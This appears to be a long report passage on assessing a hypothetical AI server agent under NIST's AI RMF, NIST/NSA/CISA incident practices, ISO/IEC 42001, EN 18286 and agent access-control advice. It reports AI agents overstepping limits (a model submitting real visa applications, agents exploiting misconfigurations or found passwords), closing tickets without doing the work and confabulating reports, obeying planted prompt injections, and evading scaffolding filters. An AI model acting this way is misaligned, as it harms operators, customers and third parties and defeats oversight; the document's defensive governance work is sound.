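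The framework's core has four functions. Govern covers the company's policies, roles and culture. Map covers the setting where a system works and what could go wrong there. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the company does about the risks it finds. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), most users would begin with Govern, continue with Map, then move to Measure or Manage, and repeat the process as circumstances change.

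The functions contain 72 subcategories: 19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage. Each describes an outcome the company should achieve. Map 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A company fully achieves this outcome whether it documents a tolerance of one lost database a year or none. NIST adds that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that a company may work with only some of the subcategories.

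### The server agent under each function

Under Govern 1.6, the company keeps an inventory of its AI systems. A list with one line for the server agent, naming its language model and the team that uses it, would satisfy this subcategory even without mentioning the agent's administrator rights. The assessor should attach the action inventory to that line.

Govern 2.3 makes the company's executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. The assessor asks which executive approved the administrator rights and learns that an engineer granted them during installation to get past an error message. The company now has to name an executive responsible for the decision, and that person may well ask why the agent needs access to the backups.

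Under Map 5.1, the company documents how likely and how large each impact is, using evidence such as public incident reports and experience with similar systems. If the agent deleted data together with the backups, the company could lose every customer's files. The company doesn't know how likely this is, so it enters the likelihood as "unknown" and, under Measure 1.1, records it as a risk it can't measure.

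After Map, the company should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. The sensible decision here is to wait until the agent can't reach the backups. But a company willing to take more risk could go ahead at once and still be following the framework.

Measure 2.3 calls for tests in conditions similar to those of actual use. Running the agent on realistic tickets in a copy of the cloud account would qualify, but the model supplier's benchmark scores would not. Measure 2.6 comes closest to setting a pass mark. The company has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". Each company sets its own tolerance, so two companies can apply the framework correctly and reach different results. An agent that deletes a wrong file in 0.8% of simulated jobs passes at a company that tolerates 1% and fails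 at one that tolerates 0.5%.

Under Manage 2.4, the company needs a way to stop a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use, and people assigned to do so. The assessor asks who can revoke the agent's credentials at three in the morning, then times that person doing it. If it takes 40 minutes because the engineer on call has no login to the cloud account, an agent that works day and night would complete about 11 more tasks in that time. The subcategory sets no time limit, so the company decides whether 40 minutes is acceptable.

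### A risk register without a verdict

By the end, the assessor has a long list of questions, some of them answered, and a risk register with a named owner for each risk. An invented extract might look like this:

| Risk | Evidence so far | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent destroys data and backups together | Its credentials cover both | Keep a copy where the credentials don't work | Head of infrastructure |
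| Agent obeys text planted in a log or email | None; nobody has tested this | Test before launch, with no mail access until then | Head of security |
| Agent closes a ticket without doing the work | One case in a sample of 50 tickets | A separate script checks the result | Operations manager |
| Supplier withdraws the language model | No rehearsed fallback | Engineers practise taking over half-finished tasks | Chief technology officer |

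The register is useful because it adds a response and an owner to the information already in the action inventory. But a customer can't tell from it whether the agent is safe enough.

The company would first need pass marks for that. NIST points out that a system meant to replace human work needs a human baseline for comparison, which is difficult to establish because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. The company may at least have records of its engineers' mistakes. If the engineers caused an outage in one of every 1,000 production changes, the same rate at 12 changes a day would mean about four outages a year. The company could require the agent to do no worse, but it would need a separate limit for errors that no engineer would make, such as deleting the backups to free disk space.

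The framework also lacks test methods. Measure 2.7 calls for the company to evaluate the agent's security, but it doesn't specify how many planted instructions to try, where to put them or what counts as a successful attack. In 2023 NIST acknowledged a lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. The gap remained for agents in April 2026, when Chu found no benchmark for attacks that unfold over several sessions. TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework for evaluating AI systems, may provide some methods. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

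The process also does not end in an attestation. A supplier could apply ten subcategories of its own choosing and advertise its agent as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". The buyer should ask which subcategories the supplier applied and ask to see the register.

An outside body could build a certificate on the framework by turning its outcomes into requirements that an agent can fail. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, took a step toward this by matching all 72 subcategories with controls from Saxton's own framework. By Saxton's count, the controls meet 47 subcategories directly and 25 in part. Saxton reviewed the mapping alone, and another author might have matched the items differently. A certificate based on such a scheme would attest that a company meets the scheme's controls, which NIST had no say in.

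### Profiles and the missing revision

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. The 2023 text mentions hiring as a possible subject, so the retailer could write a profile for its hiring agent that gives most weight to fairness and privacy. A company can also write a current profile of a system as it is and a target profile of the same system as it should be, then work on the differences. For the server agent, the current profile would record that the agent uses one administrator credential for everything, and the target profile might provide a separate, narrower credential for each kind of task. NIST does not prescribe a template for either profile.

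The best-known profile is NIST's own Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks that these systems create or make worse and suggests about 200 actions, each tied to a subcategory. Three of the risks apply directly to the server agent. The first is information security, which includes prompt injection, whether typed in by a user or hidden in material the system retrieves. The second is confabulation, the profile's word for false output presented with confidence, such as the ticket that reports a backup that was never made. The third comes from components bought from other companies, such as the language model.

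The profile gives the assessor good grounds for demanding a prompt injection test, which the general framework does not mention. But most of its twelve risks concern harmful or false content, and none specifically covers a system that does damage with valid credentials. Its suggested actions are voluntary, like the rest of the framework, and have no pass marks. A further profile, for critical infrastructure, is still a concept note, which NIST released in April 2026.

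NIST has not yet replaced the framework's 2023 text. According to a notice later added to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the institute in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That would affect Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and perhaps Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. It would make little difference to the server agent, but the retailer should watch for changes to Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, because the hiring agent's assessment depends on it. A minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one 2.0, so a supplier that claims to follow the framework should state which version it means.

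### "AI" becomes "super intelligence"

After the executive order of 29 September 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST responsible for agents, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anyone looking for NIST's newer work now has to search for "super intelligence", or SI, as well as "AI".

NIST hasn't changed its earlier publications, so the server agent is an "AI system" in the framework and an "SI agent" in guidance from October 2026. The new term doesn't imply that a system is especially capable.

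### What NIST is preparing for agents

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST, the initiative helps industry develop standards for agents, supports open-source protocols, and researches agents' security and identity. The centre had also asked the public for information on agent security, with answers due by 9 March. The subjects included threats specific to agents, human supervision, access controls, testing before release and ways to trace what an agent did, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The assessor needs requirements on these subjects, but the initiative began by collecting views on them.

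Control overlays would help the assessor most. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for computer systems. Its control AC-6, for instance, requires least privilege for users and for programs acting on their behalf. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of such controls, adapted from a general baseline. Many controls leave a value for the organization to set, such as how often to review privileges, and an overlay can set it instead. If an overlay for agents required a review every 30 days, an assessor could check the review dates and fail a company that had missed one.

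No such overlay exists yet. NIST proposed five in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed use cases. The only draft text available was a January outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. For now, the assessor can apply AC-6 directly to the server agent, but has to decide without guidance from NIST how much access a program needs when it chooses its own steps.

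The taxonomy of attacks is further along. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026, SP 2400-102) came out as a draft on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and describes countermeasures. NIST (2026) says that this edition concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them.

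With the taxonomy, the assessor can replace "agent obeys planted text" in the risk register with a standard name, and two test laboratories can check that they mean the same attack. The assessor can also use it to find attacks that the company forgot to test. It doesn't specify how many of the attacks an agent has to withstand. Because it covers attacks, it offers little on the harm an agent does without an attacker, such as wiping a mail setup to delete one email.

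### Ten practices for control incidents

The most concrete guidance on agents followed a series of incidents. In one, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

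A new White House task force then declared that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in mid-October it put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. A day later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) arranges them in five stages:

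| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Informing the public |

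The guide defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed those actions. A near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident but carries a foreseeable risk of one. The visa applications count as an incident because the model had a practice form to fill in and nobody told it to use the real one.

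For the server agent, the definition sorts events in a way that a customer might not expect:

| What the server agent does | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| Uses a password it found in a log to repair a server outside its inventory | Yes |
| Plans to do this, but a filter blocks the login | At least a near-miss |
| Deletes customers' files because of an instruction planted in an email | No, because an attacker directed it |
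| Installs a faulty update that a ticket ordered | No, because it followed its instructions |
| Sends customer data to a salesperson who has no right to it | Unclear, because the salesperson is neither the operator nor an attacker |

The agencies exclude planted instructions from control incidents because they want a category for agents that go wrong by themselves, and because such an attack would normally count as a cybersecurity incident. A supplier could therefore truthfully report a year without control incidents even if an attacker had used the agent to empty a customer's storage. A certificate for the server agent should count both control incidents and these attacks. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions with real-world impact outside the user's intent, whereas the guide includes actions that affect nobody outside the company. The assessor should use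 the guide's definition because it also covers failures that happened to do no damage.

The assessor can check more in the practices than in the framework's subcategories. Under the technical controls, the company limits the agent's network access, if possible to a list of approved addresses, routes the traffic through a monitored gateway, and builds a way to cut the agent off quickly. It also designs its security on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations", as OpenAI's models did with the package server. The server agent's company therefore can't rely on the agent not noticing that an old password still works. The assessor can ask for the list of approved addresses and try connecting to one that isn't on it.

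Even here, some of the levels are missing. The list of addresses applies only "where possible", and "rapidly" isn't defined by a number. NIST, NSA and CISA want companies to score the severity of incidents in advance but leave severity scores to future work, so each company needs its own scale for now.

The guide is also mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it adds that the practices "may also apply to deployers". The NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. The server agent's company would do well to follow the NSA's advice, but it will have to work out some of the details itself, such as whether it or the model's supplier must tell another firm if the agent breaks into that firm's server. More than 400 people discussed such problems at a workshop in May, and NIST's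 *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Supporters of voluntary guidance can point to its speed. The ten practices appeared about three months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, while the European standard on human oversight was still a draft. The guidance also fits any sector. The same 72 subcategories work for a hiring agent and a server agent, whereas the AI Act has detailed rules for the hiring agent and almost none for the server agent. NIST also doesn't set thresholds, which avoids imposing one that is too lax for a hospital or needlessly strict for a company that tests software on dummy data.

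NIST's record on speed is mixed, though. It published general practices quickly, but it has not revised the framework in almost four years, and it had released no public draft of the agent overlays 14 months after announcing them. The parts that an assessor could use to fail an agent take longer because they require agreement on numbers and test methods, whether the document is voluntary or a law.

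The main complaint is that a company can ignore all of this without consequences. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guide does recommend that companies coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But a firm whose server an agent has damaged can't insist on either, because the guide gives it no rights. NIST accepted in 2023 that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable. Agents with administrator rights are a fair example of a use where that hasn't been settled.

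Voluntary guidance can become binding when regulators or customers adopt it. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand from suppliers. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, expects that regulators may use another voluntary NIST document, a draft on cybersecurity for AI, as a benchmark for diligence. The OCC, which supervises banks, already gives its examiners a framework that covers permitted uses, human control, testing and independent challenge, so a bank that ran the server agent would have to explain its choices to an examiner. State laws and large developers' commitments to outside audits add some pressure, mostly on the companies that make the models.

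The software company has no such supervisor, so its customers have to apply the pressure. A customer could require in the contract that the agent connect only to an agreed list of addresses, that the company be able to revoke the agent's credentials within five minutes, and that it report every control incident and every successful prompt injection within 24 hours. The customer would take the subjects of these terms from NIST's guidance and set the numbers itself, and the company would be liable if it broke the terms.

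## What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit shows about an agent

After applying NIST's framework, the software company has a risk register but no attestation. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with much of the framework, and a company that meets the standard can get a certificate from an accredited body. The company can reuse its register, because NIST has published a crosswalk that matches the framework's subcategories with clauses in the standard's final draft. The certificate covers the company's management system, so what it shows about the server agent depends on decisions the company makes before the audit.

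### Setting the scope

Under clause 4.3, the company decides which of its activities the management system covers. It must consider the purposes of its AI systems and the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties, and document the scope it chooses. The standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces unchanged, does not require the scope to include every AI system the company uses.

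The software company might choose the scope "development and support of the AI features in our accounting product", since customers ask about the product. The server agent would fall outside this scope because it is an internal tool, even though it can delete the data customers store in the product. A careful auditor might object, but the company could reply that the agent belongs to its IT operations.

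A customer should read the scope statement first. If it lists only products, the customer should ask which AI systems have access to the servers those products run on.

### Clauses 4 to 10

Suppose the company does include the server agent. ISO/IEC 42001's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same structure as ISO's other management-system standards.

| Clause | What the company must do | Possible evidence about the server agent |
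|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, the interested parties and the scope | A scope statement that includes the agent |
| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A named owner for the agent |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives | A risk assessment and a list of controls |
| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and control documents | Training records of the engineers who supervise the agent |
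| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and for significant changes | A new assessment from the week the agent got access to mail |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and report to top management | Monthly error figures and an internal audit report |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet requirements and deal with their causes | A file on the ticket that the agent closed without doing the work |

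Clause 6 matters most for the agent's credentials. The company first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then estimates each risk's likelihood, where applicable, and its consequences for the company, individuals and societies. Repeated assessments must be able to produce consistent results, so two engineers who rate the same agent should reach similar conclusions. The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

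A separate impact assessment covers the effects on people, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. If a clinic keeps patient records on the servers, the assessment should include harm to its patients, even if the contract limits what the company would have to pay.

The company then decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. It compares these controls with the reference list in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any it needs. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and justifies including or excluding each one. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

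### The Annex A controls that matter for agents

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups. These are the most relevant to the server agent:

| Control | Subject | What the assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.2 to A.5.5 | Impact assessment | Who suffers if the agent deletes or leaks data? |
| A.6.2.4 | Verification and validation | Which tests did the company define, and what counts as a pass? |
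| A.6.2.6 | Operation and monitoring | Who notices a failed task, and who repairs the damage? |
| A.6.2.8 | Event logs | What does the agent record while it works? |
| A.9.4 | Intended use | Does the agent do only what its documentation describes? |
| A.10.3 | Suppliers | What does the company require of the language model's supplier? |

An assessor should check control numbers against the standard, because some compliance websites get them wrong. Adjudon's *ISO 42001 for AI Management Systems* labels A.6.2.4 as impact assessment, and myctrl.tools' *AI System Logs* lists logs under A.7.3, which covers the acquisition of data. A company that relied on Adjudon's table could file an impact assessment under A.6.2.4 and overlook that it had never defined the tests that this control requires.

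The controls are broad, and a company can satisfy some of them with little effort. A.6.2.8 requires the company to decide when to keep event logs, and at a minimum to keep them while the system is in use. The guidance in Annex B suggests recording the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and any outputs outside its intended range. A company could follow part of this guidance and still not record the commands that the server agent ran. A.9.4 requires the company to use the agent as its documentation describes, but a company that built the agent also wrote that documentation. If the stated use is "administers the cloud account", deleting backups may well count as intended use.

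None of the 38 controls mentions credentials or access rights. The standard's clearest passage on permissions is a note about who may view or change the company's documents. A.4.4 requires the company to document "tooling resources", but the guidance lists algorithms, evaluation methods and other tools for building AI systems, not the tools that an agent calls. The guidance also gives examples of threats specific to AI, including data poisoning (corrupting training data), model stealing (copying a model) and model inversion (reconstructing the data behind a model). The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include prompt injection.

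Annex D helps explain some of these omissions. It notes that information security applies to AI systems as it does to other technology, and recommends combining the standard with others, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. ISO/IEC 27001 lists a control on privileged access rights. If the company also holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the cloud account, the auditor for that certificate may ask who reviews administrator accounts, which should include the agent's account. The company sets the scope of each certificate separately, so the assessor should check that both cover the server agent.

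ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the company to add its own controls where those in Annex A are not enough. A company that sees the danger to its backups should therefore add one, such as keeping a copy that the agent can't access with its credentials. But if the company has overlooked the danger, it won't learn of it from the controls in Annex A.

### The audit

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which IEC (2025) describes as additional requirements for AI. Its contents list (ISO, 2025) includes auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, the time an audit should take and the scope of certification. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates predate it.

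The initial audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for the second. For the server agent, the documents would include the scope statement, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. In the second stage, the auditor checks whether the company does what its documents describe by interviewing staff, observing work and examining a sample of records. The company must deal with any major nonconformity (a serious failure to meet a requirement) before the certifier can issue the certificate. Surveillance audits follow in later years.

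Suppose an auditor sees in the log that the server agent first read mail on 3 March, but the latest risk assessment is from January and doesn't mention mail. Access to mail is a significant change, so the company should have repeated the assessment, and the auditor can record a nonconformity. The auditor can also ask the engineer on call what happens when the agent closes a ticket without doing the work. If the engineer has never heard of the manual's procedure for this, the company has another problem to fix.

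Under A.6.2.4, the auditor checks that the company has defined tests and criteria for using them, then looks at the results, but doesn't normally test the agent. If the company ran 500 simulated maintenance jobs and none contained a planted instruction, the auditor may ask why, but the standard doesn't prescribe that test. Speeki, a compliance vendor, similarly distinguishes a management-system standard from a technical one, which would specify how to build an AI system and how accurate it must be.

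### How a certified company can keep a dangerous agent

If the company has 12 AI systems in scope and the auditor examines the records of four chosen at random, there is a two-in-three chance of missing the server agent. Auditors can give priority to riskier systems, but they identify these partly from the company's own risk ratings, so an agent that the company has rated "medium" could easily be left out.

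Even if the auditor picks the server agent, its paperwork may be in order. The company may have assessed the loss of data together with the backups as severe but unlikely, and proposed logging and an on-call engineer as controls. The head of infrastructure may have signed off on the remaining risk because separate credentials would take two months to set up. The auditor would find the assessment, the signature, the logs and the engineer's training record, and the company would get its certificate while the agent kept administrator rights over the backups.

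The auditor may think this is a bad decision and can press the company on its reasons, but can record a nonconformity only if the company has failed to meet a requirement. The agent's administrator rights breach a requirement if the company's own policy calls for least privilege, or if its risk criteria classify any permanent loss of customer data as unacceptable. Without such a rule, the auditor has much weaker grounds for a nonconformity. A company with strict rules that it sometimes breaks could therefore have a harder audit than one with vague rules, even if the first company's agents are safer.

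Customers can learn more than the certificate shows by asking for the statement of applicability and the entry on the agent's remaining risks. The standard requires the company to make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives a customer grounds to ask but no clear right to an answer. A customer with enough bargaining power can add that right to the contract.

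### The case for certifying the organisation

Defenders of the standard can reply that most companies don't choose excessive access deliberately. An engineer gave the server agent administrator rights as a shortcut, and no executive knew. A company that applies ISO/IEC 42001 properly has to assess the agent's risks, compare them with its own criteria and get a manager to accept the remaining risks. Many managers would refuse to sign once they saw that one mistake could destroy the backups. If the manager does sign and the agent later deletes the backups, it will at least be clear who accepted the risk.

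The standard can also help with agents the company hasn't bought yet, because a working management system should cover the helpdesk agent that arrives in six months, which a test of the server agent can't do. If the company finds that the server agent has more access than company policy allows, clause 10.2 requires the company to find the cause and check whether similar problems exist elsewhere. The company would then have reason to examine every other agent's credentials. Control A.3.3 calls for a process for reporting concerns, and the guidance recommends protecting people who use it from reprisals. The engineer who installed the agent could use this process to admit the shortcut.

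ISO presents it as an advantage that the standard manages risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A more specific standard, written in 2023 around that year's AI products, might already be out of date.

This is a good case for asking suppliers to have a management system, and an outside audit gives them more reason to maintain it than NIST's voluntary framework does. It is a weaker case for relying on the certificate when deciding whether to trust a particular agent. The process works only if someone at the company recognises the danger and a manager takes it seriously. A company can meet the formal requirements even if that manager's judgement is poor. ISO advertises benefits such as greater trust and cost savings, but gives no figures on whether certified companies have fewer incidents.

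### How EN 18286 differs

EN 18286, the European quality-management standard for the AI Act, resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in many ways but is built around the Act's legal requirements. According to a comparison by the certification company SGS, *EN 18286 a new European standard for AI quality management* (2026), EN 18286 puts more emphasis on technical documentation, testing and monitoring after sale.

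| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The organisation's objectives and risks | The provider's duties under the AI Act |
| Main users | Developers, providers and users of AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Choice of controls | The organisation chooses and gives reasons | The provider must meet the requirements that apply |
| Presumption of conformity with the Act | None | For the quality management system, with limits |

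ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act also define "risk" differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and requires the company to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. For the hiring agent's vendor, slow sales could be a risk under ISO/IEC 42001, but not under the Act.

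ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment for people outside the company and a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including legal ones, so its contrast with EN 18286 is only partial. The standards differ mainly in how much the company can decide for itself. Suppose the vendor finds that the hiring agent ranks older applicants too low. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it must consider this finding in its risk assessment, but its managers may accept part of the risk. Under EN 18286, the vendor needs a strategy for complying with the Act, and its managers can't waive a legal duty to the applicants.

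An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not cover everything the Act requires of a quality management system. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) states that existing standards "do not map" to the duties in Article 17 as written. Its table shows that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides the required strategy for compliance, including conformity assessment. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can still build on it, because BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) points to a mapping between such a system and the Act's obligations.

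The names of the standards may confuse buyers. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without changing its content, according to iTeh Standards, and the European edition is called EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. A vendor can truthfully advertise a certificate for "the European standard on AI management", but being a European standard doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

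ISO/IEC 42001 is less strict than EN 18286 but more relevant to the server agent, because much of EN 18286 concerns legal duties that the software company doesn't have.

### What the companion documents add

Several other ISO/IEC documents cover subjects that ISO/IEC 42001 treats only briefly.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessments | Published in 2025 |
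| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | Published on 14 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Draft, open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 22989, amendment | Terms for generative AI | In preparation in 2025 |

ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. According to ADR Association's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the standard covers how AI systems and their foreseeable applications affect individuals, groups and society. The guidance could help the assessor complete the list of affected people in the action inventory, for instance by adding the clinic's patients. But an impact assessment starts from what the company expects the agent to do, so if the company has forgotten that the agent can create administrator accounts, the assessment will probably overlook the consequences too.

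ISO/IEC 27090 fills a clearer gap, because it covers prompt injection. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a review by an independent website, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, which has about a page on each describing the attack, its possible consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it. The review criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders, and notes that it excludes AI systems that attack other AI systems. The company could use the standard to protect the server agent from instructions planted in an email. It would be less useful against a salesperson who gets customer data by opening a ticket, or an agent that deletes the wrong directory with no attacker involved.

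The draft of ISO/IEC 42105 covers human control and monitoring of AI systems. According to *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), it extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Agents need such guidance because their overseers may have to stop them halfway through a task. But since it will only be guidance, the company would not have to follow even a sensible recommendation on how quickly an engineer should be able to stop the server agent.

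ISO/IEC 22989 supplies the vocabulary for ISO/IEC 42001. Its 2022 edition already defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. The definition is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner and doesn't mention language models, tools or credentials. The standard also ranks systems by their level of automation. Nannini and colleagues use this scale to define a fully autonomous agent as one at level 5, and distinguish it from a theoretical system that could change its own goals or domain of use without outside control. The scale measures how much a system does without human help, not how much damage it can do. If the server agent worked as independently with read-only credentials as with administrator rights, it would be at the same level in both cases. New terms for generative AI could make audit reports clearer, but they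 wouldn't limit the agent's access.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't make any of this guidance compulsory, so an auditor can't fail the software company merely for ignoring ISO/IEC 27090. But the company can add controls from ISO/IEC 27090 to its statement of applicability. If it commits to testing the server agent with planted instructions every month, the auditor can ask for the results and record a nonconformity if two months are missing.

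## Checking access limits, human approval and logs

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mainly checks how the software company makes decisions about its server agent. To find out what the agent can do, an assessor has to inspect its access limits, approval steps and logs. The assessor can do much of this without running the language model.

### An instruction is not an access limit

The instruction "do not delete backups" makes a deletion less likely, but the model may still output a delete request by mistake or because of a planted instruction. If it does, the scaffolding sends the request with the administrator credential, and the cloud service deletes the backups.

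An access limit takes effect later, at the interface the agent calls. When the delete request reaches the cloud account, the interface checks the rights attached to the credential and refuses the request if they don't include deletion. Nothing the model has read can change the result, which is why Nannini and colleagues want access limits outside the model.

A filter in the scaffolding is stronger than an instruction but weaker than a limit in the cloud account. The server agent can edit its own files, so it might alter the filter. If it has a shell, it can call the cloud account without going through the filter. The company must also remove the agent's right to change permissions, or the agent could restore any access it has lost.

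To test the limit, the assessor puts a decoy file among the backups and uses the agent's credential to send a delete request by hand. If the file is deleted, only the instruction was protecting the backups.

### Advice from NIST and the NCSC

Official advice on agents' access is recent and unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from February, consists mostly of questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. The paper proposes a project to try out existing identity standards on agents inside companies, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project is meant to produce a practice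 guide with worked examples, but its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the comments as input for a draft project description.

NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, published on 27 August, draws on the comments and gives firmer advice. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, using short-lived and narrow credentials, confining agents that run on staff computers, and not relying too heavily on human approval. A second NIST post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October with principles for the systems that manage agents' identities. Neither post is a standard, so an assessor can draw on them but can't fail an agent for departing from them.

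Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice. The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they deploy it, and to work out what could go wrong with its prompts, tools and networks. It also warns against relying solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework.

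### A separate identity for each agent

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a team connects in a hurry through an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority and changes it made to suppliers' bank details. The investigators have only chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which clearly shows what happened.

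If the retailer lets the hiring agent use a recruiter's login, the applicant database records the agent's rejections under the recruiter's name, and the recruiter may have to answer for decisions they never saw. This case is hypothetical, but NIST says people commonly give agents their personal or work logins.

The assessor asks for a list of the agent's accounts and who is responsible for each, then checks whether anyone other than the agent uses them. An account is suspicious if it is older than the agent or has logins from an engineer's laptop.

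### No more authority than the requester has

A separate identity doesn't stop the agent from becoming a confused deputy, as with the salesperson who opens a ticket to get a customer extract. To prevent this, the database has to check two sets of rights and allow only what both contain:

> allowed actions = agent's rights for this task ∩ requester's rights

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". The salesperson's rights don't include the database, so the request fails however the ticket is worded. If the agent passes the task to another agent, the rights can stay the same or shrink, but they can't grow. NIST points to a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry the original authorisation from one agent to the next.

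The requester's identity must come from the login to the ticket system, because a display name is easy to fake, as the laboratory study of six agents showed. The assessor opens a ticket from a test account without database rights and asks for the extract, then tries again using the head of engineering's display name. The control has failed if either ticket produces any customer data. Scheduled jobs have no requester, so each needs a named owner whose rights limit the job's access.

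The rule has a gap that Booth and colleagues leave as an open question. A support worker may be allowed to open any customer's contract, one at a time. If the agent opens all of them and compiles a price list, each access is permitted, but the worker may have no right to see the list. A limit on how many records the agent can read for one ticket would help.

### Credentials that expire

Many agents use a fixed key that works for months. Anyone who obtains a copy can use it, and NIST notes that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key that lasts only 30 minutes has expired by the time most thieves find it. NIST also recommends binding a credential to its holder, so that a stolen copy doesn't work without a second secret that the agent never sends.

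The assessor asks for a list of every credential with its issue date, expiry date and last use, then searches the agent's files and logs for any missing from the list. The NCSC advises counting keys, access grants and open sessions as part of the damage an agent could do. If an engineer has to cut the agent off, disabling the account may leave an earlier session running, so the assessor should ask the engineer to revoke everything, then try each credential again.

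Credential expiry protects mainly against theft. A working agent receives a new credential whenever the old one expires, so a short lifetime does little to stop the agent's own mistakes unless the new credential is also limited to the current task.

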